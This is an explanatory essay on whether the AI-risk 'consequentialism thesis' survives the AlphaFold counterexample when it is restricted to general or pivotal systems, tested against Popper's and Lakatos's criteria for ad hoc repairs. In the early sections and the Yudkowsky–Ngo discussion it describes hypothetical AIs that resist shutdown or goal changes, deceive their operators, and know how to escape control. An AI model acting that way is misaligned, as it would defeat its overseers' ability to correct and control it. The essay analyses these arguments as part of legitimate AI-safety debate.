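# Is the consequentialism thesis about AI saved by limiting it to general or pivotal capability?

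## The thesis, its qualifiers and why AlphaFold seems to refute it

The consequentialism thesis, a claim in the theory of AI risk, is that an AI system above some level of capability will, at least by default, work by choosing actions for their predicted consequences. It is distinct from the ethical theory called consequentialism. Its best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Much of their argument that such AI would be very hard to control depends on it. Critics point to programs that beat every human expert at a hard scientific task and show no sign of pursuing any goal. Their usual example is AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Defenders answer that the thesis was always limited to AI that is general,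 or powerful enough to determine what happens to the world. The dispute over that answer is partly about AI and partly about how evidence should bear on a theory.

### Choosing actions for their consequences

A system engages in consequentialist cognition when it does X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome Y that it prefers. This definition comes from *Consequentialist cognition*, an article Yudkowsky wrote for the explanatory website Arbital. The system needs to forecast the outcome of each available action, rank those outcomes, and output the action with the best forecast. Because forecasts are uncertain, a ranking alone is not enough. A coherent system needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, so that it can weigh a small chance of an excellent outcome against a near-certainty of a middling one.

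A chess program that searches many moves ahead fits the definition, because it picks a move for the positions that the move and the opponent's replies will lead to. But it forecasts only what happens on the board. Yudkowsky contrasts it with a person who makes a chess move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, and uses the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. Each step belongs to a different domain and requires different knowledge. Yudkowsky calls the ability to plan across such steps cross-domain consequentialism and regards it as a critical part of human intelligence.

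He also has a looser category, pseudoconsequentialism, for things that forecast nothing but behave as if they chose actions for their results. A program that learns the video game Pong may repeat whatever paddle movements won before. Natural selection, which has no model of prey or anything else, shaped spiders to weave webs that catch prey. The difference shows when circumstances change. For example, natural selection did not adjust when humans took up birth control.

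The thesis goes beyond these definitions by claiming that powerful AI will have this kind of cognition. Its proponents have made that claim with varying force. On Arbital it is a worry that consequentialism may be a "default outcome of optimizing anything hard enough", by analogy with evolution, which selected for reproduction until it produced humans, who plan explicitly. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to its views, is firmer, describing solving problems over a long time horizon as "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". It argues that the world is large and plans keep failing, so a system that still finishes long tasks must be good at foreseeing obstacles and getting around them, and must also be disposed to keep going. MIRI concedes that goal-orientation is not sufficient for superintelligence, since Stockfish, a chess program, would then qualify, but says it "seems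 very close to necessary".

The thesis implies danger because people can be obstacles to an AI's goal. Suppose the goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is then an obstacle in the same sense as a wall, in MIRI's example. So is a person reaching for the off-switch, because the ball is more likely to get up the hill if the AI is still running. An attempt to change the AI's goal is an obstacle for the same reason. If the AI can also predict that its operators would interfere once they understood its plans, it has a reason to deceive them. This requires only a goal, almost any goal, and enough skill at connecting actions with results, not malice or a survival instinct. Developers therefore can't get the capability without the danger if the thesis is true, though if it is false they might build systems that do superb science and have no preferences about what happens next.

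The derivation has conditions of its own. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an AI would resist an off-switch if it knows that it is a computer with an off-switch and that being off would hurt its goals, and if it can plan across domains. A chess program is a consequentialist but meets neither condition, and it is harmless. The same article compares narrow AI to a bee, which can build a hive, and a beaver, which can build a dam. Neither can study the other's work and design a stronger dam built like a honeycomb.

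### AlphaFold 2

A narrow system is highly capable in one domain and has no ability to learn others. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on AI policy, defines the term similarly and lists chess programs and AlphaFold as examples. Chess programs fit the consequentialism thesis because they choose moves for their consequences, but AlphaFold 2 does not seem to fit it.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape on which its function closely depends. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe a neural network that takes in the protein's amino acid sequence, the aligned sequences of evolutionarily related proteins and, where they exist, a few known structures of relatives. Patterns of variation among the related sequences help indicate which parts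 of the chain touch. A stack of 48 processing blocks passes information back and forth between a table of sequences and a table of pairs of amino acids. A further module turns the result into a position and an orientation for each amino acid, and the whole network then runs again on its own output to refine it. The network outputs three-dimensional coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen, with an estimate of how reliable each part is. The developers first trained a network on experimentally determined structures from a public database, penalising the distance between predicted and true atom positions. They then used it to predict structures for some 350,000 other sequences and trained the final version from scratch, drawing three quarters of the examples from the confident predictions and one quarter from the database.

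AlphaFold 2 became famous through the 14th Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP14), a blind trial on structures that laboratories had only just solved and had not published. *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of 30 November that year, gives a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids within a threshold distance of their correct position, and scientists informally treat about 90 as competitive with experiment. On the hardest class of targets the median was 87.0. Jumper and colleagues put the median error along the protein's backbone at 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method; a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The organisers' press release, CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), said that AlphaFold matched laboratory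 accuracy on around two thirds of the targets, and those targets were single proteins or parts of them, not the complexes that proteins form together. The word "superhuman" is still fair. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies it to AlphaFold because the program predicts structure from sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists.

AlphaFold doesn't seem to be a consequentialist, although something like a search goes on inside it. Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from successive stages of the network and found that easy proteins took shape within the first few layers. For a difficult one, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged pieces for many layers before it settled. But the candidates in this search are shapes of a molecule, which folds the same way whatever AlphaFold outputs,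 whereas a chess program compares futures that its own moves would help bring about. Nothing in AlphaFold's inputs or training targets concerns what happens after it delivers the coordinates, such as who reads them or whether they lead to a drug, so there is no obvious source for a preference about such things.

A defender could still save the thesis by calling AlphaFold pseudoconsequentialist, since training kept whatever settings had led to accurate structures. But if the word is used this broadly, the thesis no longer implies the danger that made it worth stating. Arbital's examples of the general pattern include an air conditioner, which engineers selected for the consequence of cold air but which does not resist being unplugged.

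### One counterexample, two theses

Proponents and critics do not always mean the same claim. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins her outline of the standard argument with the premise that if people build superhuman AI systems, "any given system is likely to be 'goal-directed'". She glosses "superhuman" as somewhat more capable than the most capable human. If that means more capable at some task, AlphaFold is included. If it means more capable all round, AlphaFold is nowhere near. The two readings make two theses:

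- The unrestricted thesis: every highly capable system is consequentialist.
- The restricted thesis: every highly capable system that is also general, or able to perform a pivotal act, is consequentialist.

AlphaFold 2 is highly capable and, on the evidence above, not consequentialist. This one case is enough to refute the unrestricted thesis, but it doesn't affect the restricted one, just as a black swan in Australia refutes "all swans are white" but not "all swans in Europe are white". A hundred more narrow scientific programs like AlphaFold wouldn't affect the restricted thesis either. Proponents often soften the wording with "likely" or "by default". A single exception then counts against the unrestricted thesis without refuting it, and a long run of exceptions would refute it, but the restricted thesis would still be unaffected.

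The thesis therefore depends on its two qualifiers. The generality qualifier limits it to systems that can learn and reason across many domains, including ones they weren't built for. The capability-threshold qualifier limits it to systems powerful enough for some stated feat, usually a pivotal act. In practice, a pivotal act is a feat large enough to prevent other actors from later building a catastrophic AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly, as any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later.

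The idea is part of a picture of the future that Yudkowsky laid out in September 2021 in a long written dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He expects a gap of three months to two years between the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can learn new domains as humans can) and the point at which too many actors have one that could destroy the world. He thinks somebody has to use that gap to stop the disaster. His usual example is an AI that designs self-replicating nanomachines and uses them to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. He isn't proposing to do this, but uses the example to show how much power the job would take.

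The bar for "pivotal" is deliberately high, because people are tempted to apply the word to anything useful. Google Maps is perfectly safe but no use for any pivotal act, and Arbital's list of events that fall short includes even curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis. So a program could cure cancer without any consequentialist cognition, and the thesis limited to pivotal capability would survive.

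A system that meets one of the two qualifiers usually meets the other, but an AI that works on proteins could meet only one. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a hypothetical AI that solves protein structure prediction, then inverts the solution to design new proteins, then solves enough engineering problems to reach molecular nanotechnology. Such an AI would have "potentially pivotal capabilities regardless of its other cognitive performance levels". AlphaFold 2 made great progress on the first step and did not attempt the others. A system that completed all of them while staying narrow would meet the threshold qualifier but not the generality qualifier. If it were also not consequentialist, it would refute the restricted thesis as stated above, but not a version that used only the generality qualifier.

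MIRI doubts that anyone could push a narrow system so far. *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (MIRI, 2025) allows that some AIs could be useful for science while remaining "weak and narrow enough to be passively safe". It sketches one way to try to build such a system: have a weak AI strip medical papers down to bare medical facts, then train a second AI on those facts alone, so that it never reads about programming or human psychology. But MIRI argues that medicine contains problems that reward general intelligence, and that an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually get smarter in general. MIRI is therefore not only restricting the thesis but also claiming that enough capability in a rich enough domain produces generality. If so, AlphaFold may be an exception to the thesis, but narrow systems in richer domains will not remain exceptions as they improve. AlphaFold's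 record is little evidence either way, because predicting the shapes of single proteins may not be a rich enough domain.

If the restricted thesis can be tested only on systems that could perform a pivotal act, the test will come too late to help anyone decide whether to build them, which makes the question more pressing than an ordinary dispute about definitions. Such systems would be transformative AI on any reading of the term, which refers to AI that changes the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy introduced the term in 2016 because he wanted one more inclusive than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". His colleague Muehlhauser (2019) complained in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

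### Two questions and three answers

One question is whether proponents stated the restriction before narrow systems had their successes or only afterwards. A separate question, easily confused with the first, is whether the restricted thesis rules out anything we could observe before transformative AI exists. An early date would clear the proponents of moving the goalposts, but a theory can be untestable from the start. Adding the restriction later would look suspicious but might be legitimate, because scientists often learn a theory's limits from a counterexample. Dates alone therefore cannot show that the restriction is ad hoc, meaning that it removes the counterexample and adds nothing new to test.

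People respond to the restriction in roughly three ways. Defenders consider it principled because, they say, the dangers always depended on planning across domains, so a system without generality was never an example of what they feared. Critics say the qualifiers make the thesis untestable. They can build on Ngo's comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, where he noted that the same argument fails for winning at chess and asked what makes curing cancer different. A third group would drop the threshold and treat consequentialism as a matter of degree. On this view, systems should look more goal-directed as they get better at long tasks, which researchers can check now.

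## How Popper and Lakatos tell an ad hoc restriction from a principled one

The usual tests for an ad hoc rescue come from the philosophers of science Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos. Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory has to forbid something. Lakatos agreed, but thought that Popper's rules would have made scientists drop Newton's physics as soon as it ran into trouble. Both were concerned with cases where someone claims that all A are B, is shown an A that is not B, and replies that the claim was only about a certain kind of A.

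### What a theory forbids

Determined defenders can reconcile any theory with any observation. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) lists four ways to do it: add an auxiliary hypothesis, change a definition, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the theorist's competence. Logic doesn't exclude any of these, so he proposes that scientists decide not to save theories in these ways. He quotes the chemist Joseph Black, who complained more than a century earlier that a "nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena".

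Scientists do need new hypotheses, though, so Popper separates good ones from bad by what the resulting theory rules out. A potential falsifier is a statement about a particular observable event that contradicts the theory, as "this swan is black" contradicts "all swans are white". The class of all its potential falsifiers is the theory's empirical content. The more a theory rules out, the more information it gives about the world, and a theory with no potential falsifiers gives none. Popper's rule is that an added hypothesis must not make the whole theory less falsifiable, and should make it more so. Similarly, he allows theorists to change a definition if they then test the result as a new theory, but not to change a word's meaning without saying so.

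A restriction on its own always fails this test. The potential falsifiers of "all A are B" are reports of an A that is not B. Restricting the claim to "all A that are C are B" removes the reports of an A that is neither C nor B, and adds no new falsifiers. This holds for any A, B and C, as long as an A that is neither C nor B is logically possible. The generality qualifier on the consequentialism thesis is one such restriction, with "general" as C.

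In Popper's example from astronomy, "all orbits of heavenly bodies are circles" forbids more than "all orbits of planets are circles", because a comet on an elliptical path would refute only the wider claim. He calls this a difference in universality. Claims also differ in precision. "All orbits of planets are circles" forbids more than "all orbits of planets are ellipses", since a circle is a special kind of ellipse. But he can't rank "all orbits of planets are circles" against "all orbits of heavenly bodies are ellipses", because each forbids something that the other allows. A theorist can therefore make up for narrowing a claim by predicting something more exact about the cases that remain.

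Popper misjudged one of his main examples. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found no sign of it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink along their direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect. Popper wrote in 1934 that this hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored agreement with the experiment. In a later footnote he calls this a mistake, which the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum had pointed out in 1959. The hypothesis was testable, and a 1932 experiment with arms of unequal length had in effect tested it and contradicted it. Popper kept the example because the hypothesis is less testable than its rival, special relativity, and so is ad hoc to a degree. His mistake shows that a critic who sees no testable consequences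 in a hypothesis may have overlooked them.

### Series of theories

Popper's rule is too strict if we apply it to the restriction alone, because anyone who corrects a refuted generalisation has to permit the thing that refuted it, and so gives up at least one potential falsifier. Lakatos (1978) offers a more workable standard in *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. A new version of a theory should keep all the unrefuted content of the old version and add more. By this standard, "all swans in Europe are white" is a bad repair because it gives up not only the refuted claim about Australia but also the claim about North America, where nobody had found a black swan.

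Lakatos also thought that scientists are often right to keep a theory that the facts contradict. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, everyone in the field knew that it did not properly explain the motion of the Moon. Lakatos therefore judges research programmes, series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions. Newton's hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To work out where to point a telescope, an astronomer also needs assumptions about how many planets there are, how heavy they are and how the atmosphere bends light. Lakatos calls these the protective belt. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the hard core and change something in the belt. A good programme also has guiding ideas about what to change, which he calls its positive heuristic.

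This would let people defend any theory forever, so Lakatos adds a way to judge the changes. A series of theories is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts something its predecessor did not, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A programme is progressing if it is both, and degenerating otherwise. Defenders of a degenerating programme keep changing it to accommodate failures without making new predictions that come true.

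Attempts to explain the orbits of Uranus and Mercury show the difference. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws and the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 Johann Galle looked near Le Verrier's position and found Neptune. Mercury posed a similar problem, because the point where it passes closest to the Sun shifts a little faster than Newton's theory allows. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit was responsible. Astronomers spent decades looking for the supposed planet, which they named Vulcan, but it wasn't there. Both proposals protected Newton's laws from a conflicting observation, and both gave astronomers a place to look. Nobody in 1859 could have known from the logic of the Vulcan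 proposal that it would fail.

Lakatos distinguishes three senses in which a change can be ad hoc:

- It has no new content. His examples include what he calls exception-barring, which means restricting a claim so that known exceptions fall outside it.
- It has new content, but nobody has confirmed any of it. He puts the shrinking objects of FitzGerald and Lorentz here, and Vulcan belongs with them.
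- It has new content, perhaps with some of it confirmed, but it doesn't come from the programme's own guiding ideas. Lakatos thinks this is why Max Planck disliked the radiation formula that he produced in 1900, and called it arbitrary even though it was perfectly testable.

Some of these faults are much more serious than others. Planck's formula was correct, and within two months he had derived it. An unconfirmed prediction may still be confirmed later. A change that adds no new content is the worst, because no future observation can count in its favour. This is usually what people mean when they accuse someone of moving the goalposts.

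Verdicts of this kind are also provisional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives an embarrassing example. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that attempts to explain IQ differences between groups by their environments were a degenerating programme. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that IQ scores had risen enormously from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme became the more successful one. Lakatos accepted that such comebacks happen and asked only that both sides keep a public record of their successes and failures. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard is hardly a standard if it never requires anyone to abandon a programme, and the encyclopedia entry treats the problem as still open. Lakatos's tests can therefore show that a defence has made no progress so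 far, but not that its defenders are irrational to continue.

### The picture frame

Lakatos's work on mathematics gives a more favourable account of some restrictions, even though exception-barring, his own example of a change with no new content, suggests that every bare restriction is ad hoc. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos 1963), a teacher and students argue about a formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Leonhard Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

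Augustin-Louis Cauchy later offered a proof that treats the solid as hollow and made of thin rubber. If we cut out one face, we can stretch the rest flat on a table. One face has gone, so the formula is right if the flat network has V − E + F = 1. We then draw lines from corner to corner until every region is a triangle. This doesn't change the total, because each line adds one edge and splits one region into two. Next we remove triangles one at a time, starting from the outside. The total still doesn't change, because each step removes either one edge and one region, or two edges, one corner and one region. The single triangle left at the end has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

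A picture frame made of four bars, with mitred joints at the corners, has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The formula fails. There are several ways to respond, and it helps to have a few more solids to compare:

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F | Convex? | Does Cauchy's proof work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| L-shaped block | 12 | 18 | 8 | 2 | No | Yes |
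| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | No | No |
| Cube with a square tunnel through it | 16 | 24 | 10 | 2 | No | No |

Exception-barring is the easy response. A cautious mathematician could say that the formula holds for all polyhedra except picture frames, and add further exceptions as they turn up. Another option is to claim the formula only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. That claim is true, but it needlessly excludes the L-shaped block, for which the formula also holds, and it does not explain why the formula fails for the frame. At the extreme, one could call a polyhedron "Eulerian" if V − E + F = 2 and say that the formula holds for all Eulerian polyhedra. Nothing could refute that, because the only way to find out whether a solid is Eulerian is to calculate V − E + F.

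In Lakatos's better method, lemma-incorporation, one finds the lemma (a step in the proof) that the counterexample breaks and makes it a condition of the theorem. The picture frame breaks the stretching step, because with one face cut out, the rubber still runs all the way round the hole and will not lie flat. The theorem is therefore restricted to solids whose surface does lie flat once a face is removed. The philosopher Gregory Currie describes the change in logical form as one from "all P are Q" to "all P′ are Q", where P′ combines the premises that the proof uses.

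For polyhedra, this is still a restriction, and by Popper's measure it still gives up potential falsifiers. Excluding every solid with a hole also excludes some for which the formula is right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the formula holds for a cube with a square tunnel drilled through it. But the proof doesn't work there, because the two faces that the tunnel pierces are rings, and a first line drawn across a ring does not split it in two.

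In return, lemma-incorporation gives a reason for the restriction and some new knowledge. Anyone can check whether a surface would lie flat before counting a single corner. The proof also extends beyond Euler's conjecture, since it doesn't require straight edges or flat faces. For example, a traditional stitched football has 60 corners, 90 seams and 32 patches, and 60 − 90 + 32 = 2. Once mathematicians knew that the hole caused the failure, they could also ask what holes do in general. If no face is a ring, each tunnel through a solid lowers the total by 2, so a frame with two windows must give −2. The picture frame, once an exception, is then an instance of a wider law. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a post on the mathematics blog The n-Category Café, makes a related point. The class that mathematicians had marked off to save the formula turned out to be worth defining anyway,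 because it consists of the polyhedra that one could deform into a sphere (leaving aside oddities such as the drilled cube).

A restriction is harder to judge when a counterexample contradicts an argument's conclusion but none of its stated premises. The argument must then have a hidden premise, and Currie describes how mathematicians find it, state it and add it to the theorem. This is legitimate in mathematics, where others can check that the repaired proof works. In a looser argument it is a temptation, because a defender can always say that the missing condition was assumed all along. To check such a claim, one can look for the exact step that fails for the counterexample, then see whether the argument works when the condition holds.

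### Whether dates should count

Lakatos at first gave a theory credit only for predicting facts that nobody yet knew. In 1915, Einstein's general relativity explained the shift in Mercury's orbit without Vulcan, and physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory. But astronomers had known about the shift for more than half a century, so under Lakatos's original rule it should not have counted as a novel fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an amendment proposed by Lakatos's co-author Elie Zahar. Under it, a fact that rival programmes do not predict can count as novel even if people already know it, provided that nobody designed the programme's hard core to explain it. Einstein had designed his theory to solve other problems, so the shift in Mercury's orbit counts as novel.

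John Worrall, who edited Lakatos's papers with Currie, developed the idea further, and philosophers now call it use-novelty. A fact counts as novel if the theorist didn't use it to build the theory. Suppose a scientist fits a curve to ten measurements. The curve's agreement with those ten is little evidence for it. But an eleventh measurement, taken years ago and not used in the fit, tests the curve just as well as one taken tomorrow.

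A more radical objection is that none of this history should matter. Lakatos traces it to John Stuart Mill, who complained in 1843 about people who gave a hypothesis extra credit for predicting things that observers confirmed only later. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that the probability of a theory given some evidence depends on the theory and the evidence, not on which came first. Use-novelty doesn't depend on when a fact was discovered, but it doesn't fully escape the objection. Two people could arrive at the same theory, one using a certain fact and the other not, and it would be strange if the theory were better supported for one of them than for the other.

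Mill and Keynes seem right about the theory itself. But we rarely know exactly how well a theory fits its evidence, and knowing when a condition was proposed can help us judge. Someone who has already seen an exception can always find a condition that excludes it. If the condition was proposed before the exception was known, that is a sign that nobody tailored it to the exception. This sign is most useful when the argument is too loose to check whether the condition follows from it. We can check this in Cauchy's proof, so it doesn't matter that the condition came after the picture-frame counterexample.

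### Five questions to ask of a restriction

The tests reduce to five questions:

1. Did its proponents state the restriction before the counterexample appeared?
2. Does the restriction follow from the argument for the theory?
3. Can people tell which cases it covers without knowing how those cases turned out?
4. Does the restricted theory make new predictions?
5. Has anyone confirmed any of them?

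Only question 1 is entirely about dates. Questions 2 and 3 don't depend on them, and someone who had never heard of the dispute could answer both from a clear statement of the theory and its argument. Question 4 depends on what "new" means. Popper requires only that the theory now forbid something it used to allow, which is a matter of logic. The early Lakatos also requires the fact to be unknown, while Zahar accepts a known fact if the theory was not built around it. The answer to question 5 can change with time, as it did for Neptune within months, but an old observation can confirm a theory if nobody used it to build the theory.

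A restriction can pass some questions and fail others. The condition from Cauchy's proof fails question 1 and passes the rest. "All swans in Europe are white" passes question 3, because a map shows where Europe is, but no argument supports it and it predicts nothing that the old claim did not. "Eulerian" fails question 3, so it cannot pass questions 4 or 5 either. If we can tell whether a case is covered only by checking whether it fits the theory, no case can count against the theory.

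## The case that the generality condition follows from the theory

Defenders of the consequentialism thesis say that the generality condition follows from their argument, much as the condition on Euler's formula came from Cauchy's proof. The fullest version of their case is in the September 2021 conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, which Yudkowsky's MIRI colleague Nate Soares moderated. Ngo thought people might build AIs that understand the world far better than humans do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky replied that this looks easy only to someone who doesn't see how much the ability to understand the world has in common with the ability to pursue goals in it.

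### From hard problems to general ability

Yudkowsky fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and asked readers not to treat any of them as his main argument. Several of them do fit together, though:

1. Some problems are hard because solving them means solving many different subproblems.
2. Patterns of reasoning that work across all the subproblems are easier to find than a separate solution to each, so training will usually find the shared patterns first.
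3. Shared patterns also work in domains that the AI never trained on.
4. They include searching for actions whose predicted results score well, which is consequentialist cognition.

If this is right, developers who train an AI until it can solve such a problem will get a general consequentialist whether they wanted one or not. They train a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts its internal numbers in small steps that reduce its errors, so they don't choose the patterns it learns.

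Building a machine out of molecules requires choosing materials, working out an order of assembly, finding out why a prototype failed and deciding what to measure next. A network could acquire four unrelated skills for these jobs. But a network that can predict the results of an action and judge whether they would be an improvement will find all four jobs easier, so acquiring this one ability leads to progress on each of them.

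Yudkowsky uses cars to illustrate how abilities carry over. If developers train an AI only on red cars until it drives them very well, it will be able to drive blue cars too, because steering and braking don't depend on the paint. They might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to. In this comparison, driving red cars stands for designing molecular machines, and driving blue cars stands for outwitting the people in charge.

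The first step of the argument doesn't apply to AlphaFold 2. It answers one kind of question about different proteins, so nothing forced it to find patterns that cover many kinds of subproblem. The conversations took place about nine months after AlphaFold 2's success at CASP14, so they aren't evidence that anyone had the generality condition in mind beforehand. But the condition does follow from the argument, and we can explain why AlphaFold 2 fails it without mentioning whether AlphaFold 2 has goals.

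The argument also commits Yudkowsky to more than restricting the thesis to general systems would. "All general systems are consequentialist" implies nothing about narrow systems. Yudkowsky starts from the task and concludes that the first system able to do it will be general. If a narrow program designed working nanomachines before any general AI could, that would count heavily against his argument, but not against the restricted claim.

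Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), a list of arguments that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, gives a separate reason to expect generality. An AI can learn Go from millions of practice games, but it can't feasibly learn to build nanotechnology from a million failed attempts. An AI that succeeds must therefore cope with situations far outside its training. This argument doesn't depend on which patterns training finds first. But it shows only that the AI must generalise a long way within engineering, not that it must also become good at manipulating people.

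Ngo questioned the move from search to danger with the example of an AI that plans for hypothetical situations but never carries out the plans. He thought such an AI would do consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. Yudkowsky accepted that it might be somewhat safer, but argued that if someone described the actual situation to it as a hypothetical, it would produce plans for the real world without any internal change. Soares added that a plan that reliably succeeds in a complicated world must include ways to recover from interference, whoever or whatever wrote it. This defence concerns how powerful the plans are more than how general the planner is, so it supports the capability-threshold qualifier. It also gives a second reason to exclude AlphaFold, because a list of atomic coordinates isn't a plan.

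### Five tasks in order of danger

The argument implies that some scientific work is much safer than other work. Yudkowsky never set out a full ranking in one place, but his remarks to Ngo put five tasks in roughly this order, from least to most dangerous:

| Task | What the AI has to do that it did not have to do before |
|---|---|
| Prove theorems in a form that a computer can check | Search for steps that lead to the theorem |
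| Explain observations that it did nothing to cause | Form hypotheses about the real world |
| Do science with experiments of its own | Choose actions for what they will reveal |
| Design nanosystems | Invent concepts in an unfamiliar field and make devices that work there |
| Solve the alignment problem | Write AI code and model human psychology in detail |

Proofs come first because a computer can check them and they need not be about anything physical. In science, people usually have to understand and judge the results, and the AI has to model the real world. If the AI also plans experiments, it has to look for a set-up whose outcome would distinguish between hypotheses. That means choosing an action for its predicted consequences, which is consequentialist cognition by definition.

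Ngo suggested an AI that studies a file of results from a particle collider it did not build or run. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be really less dangerous. He warned that training might still produce an AI able to plan experiments, if that was a simple way to do well on the data, but said that the task itself no longer required it.

Ngo himself proposed the last task on the list. He hoped that AIs would help solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its developers intend, before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky considered this more dangerous than nanotechnology, which he already called lethally dangerous, because an AI that understands AI code and human minds in detail knows exactly what it would need to escape control. He was less definite about the gap between planning experiments and designing nanosystems, and sometimes mentioned the two together.

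Anyone can place a task in this order by looking at what it involves, before seeing how the AI behaves. AlphaFold belongs near the safe end because laboratories had already collected its data and its developers had decided what question it should answer. But Yudkowsky could think of no pivotal act that needs only the safer tasks. If he is right, the thesis's two qualifiers are connected, because the feats powerful enough to be pivotal also require general ability.

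### Protein folding and nanotechnology

Ngo asked what distinguishes predicting how a protein folds from a problem such as designing nanotechnology that assembles itself into a computer. Yudkowsky thought their whole disagreement might depend on the answer. If the two problems did not differ in kind, he said, people could "just safely go do that using AlphaFold 3", meaning a future successor as harmless as AlphaFold 2. He didn't believe this, but he accepted that enough similarity between the problems would undermine his position.

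Yudkowsky was more specific about the difference between AlphaFold and an AI that could invent nanotechnology when he and Ngo returned to it in a later conversation. He said AlphaFold lacks the concepts a nanotechnologist would need, and has no machinery for inventing them or for using them if it had them. Inventing nanotechnology, he argued, would require dropping assumptions that had worked before, finding new ways to represent a problem, deciding which questions to ask and planning how to answer them. An AI would have to do all this in fields where nobody could give it a billion practice examples. He asked why an AI that could do so much would fail to notice that the world contains humans.

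Ngo wondered whether engineers need such deep principles, since a car consists of thousands of parts that each do one thing. Yudkowsky answered that steam engines did not work until people had the mathematics of heat. But Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines, although James Watt measured heat carefully when he improved on Newcomen's design. So engineers can make some progress by tinkering, though this doesn't show that they could develop nanotechnology that way.

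The lack of examples is harder to overcome. Ngo suggested that if an AI needs simulations that don't exist, developers could train another narrow system to supply them. Yudkowsky replied that developers would also need examples to train that system, and wouldn't have them. Ngo found the overall case fairly persuasive, but still expected people to think of increasingly clever uses for narrow systems.

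In the September conversations, Yudkowsky had also considered whether an AI could build nanotechnology the way a beaver builds dams, with a collection of specialised learning abilities and no general one. He objected that no animal has evolved to make itself iron claws, which would mean finding ore, burning wood into charcoal and building a furnace. Humans do such things because they can learn new domains. But he immediately weakened this objection by noting that no animal plays chess either, and chess programs play it without being general. Ngo added that evolution often fails at things engineers find easy, such as wheels, and that people can do the parts of a job that a narrow AI can't.

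Yudkowsky considered whether an AI could be good only at designing nanosystems, and not at manipulating people, and answered "Perhaps, but not by default". He thought gradient descent might accumulate enough shallow patterns to make an AI nanoengineer that never learns enough about the wider world to notice people. He called this one of the more plausible miracles that anyone could specify in advance, but said he didn't expect it.

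Yudkowsky calls the imagined nanoengineer consequentialist even though it is narrow. It would choose designs for their predicted effects, as a chess program chooses moves. Its existence would therefore be consistent with the claim that any system capable of a pivotal act is consequentialist. But it would refute the claim that any such system must be dangerous in the way he describes, because it would have no model of off-switches or of people who could use them. So the step from consequentialism to danger also depends on generality.

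### Possible, but not first

Ngo summarised Yudkowsky as saying that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks will need to search in a general and flexible way. Yudkowsky objected to the word "need", writing that "very very little is universally necessary" across all the minds that someone could design. He thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5, or a driver of red cars that is helpless in a blue one. But he claims that the first good driver of red cars that gradient descent finds will probably be able to drive blue cars too.

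Yudkowsky made the same correction repeatedly. For example, Ngo wrote that, on Yudkowsky's view, no training regime would produce an AI that thinks almost entirely about its task and hardly at all about manipulating people. Yudkowsky limited this claim to the training regimes that people come up with first, in the months or years before somebody else destroys the world. His position is therefore about which kind of system will reach a capability first, not which kinds are possible.

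He has not always worded it so carefully. According to MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, "you can't build a system" that drives only red cars, because "all" methods of driving red cars carry over to blue ones. The preamble states that nothing on the list is impossible in principle. These statements are consistent if "can't" means "can't with present methods, in the time available", but a reader who saw only the item about cars would take it as a claim about every possible system.

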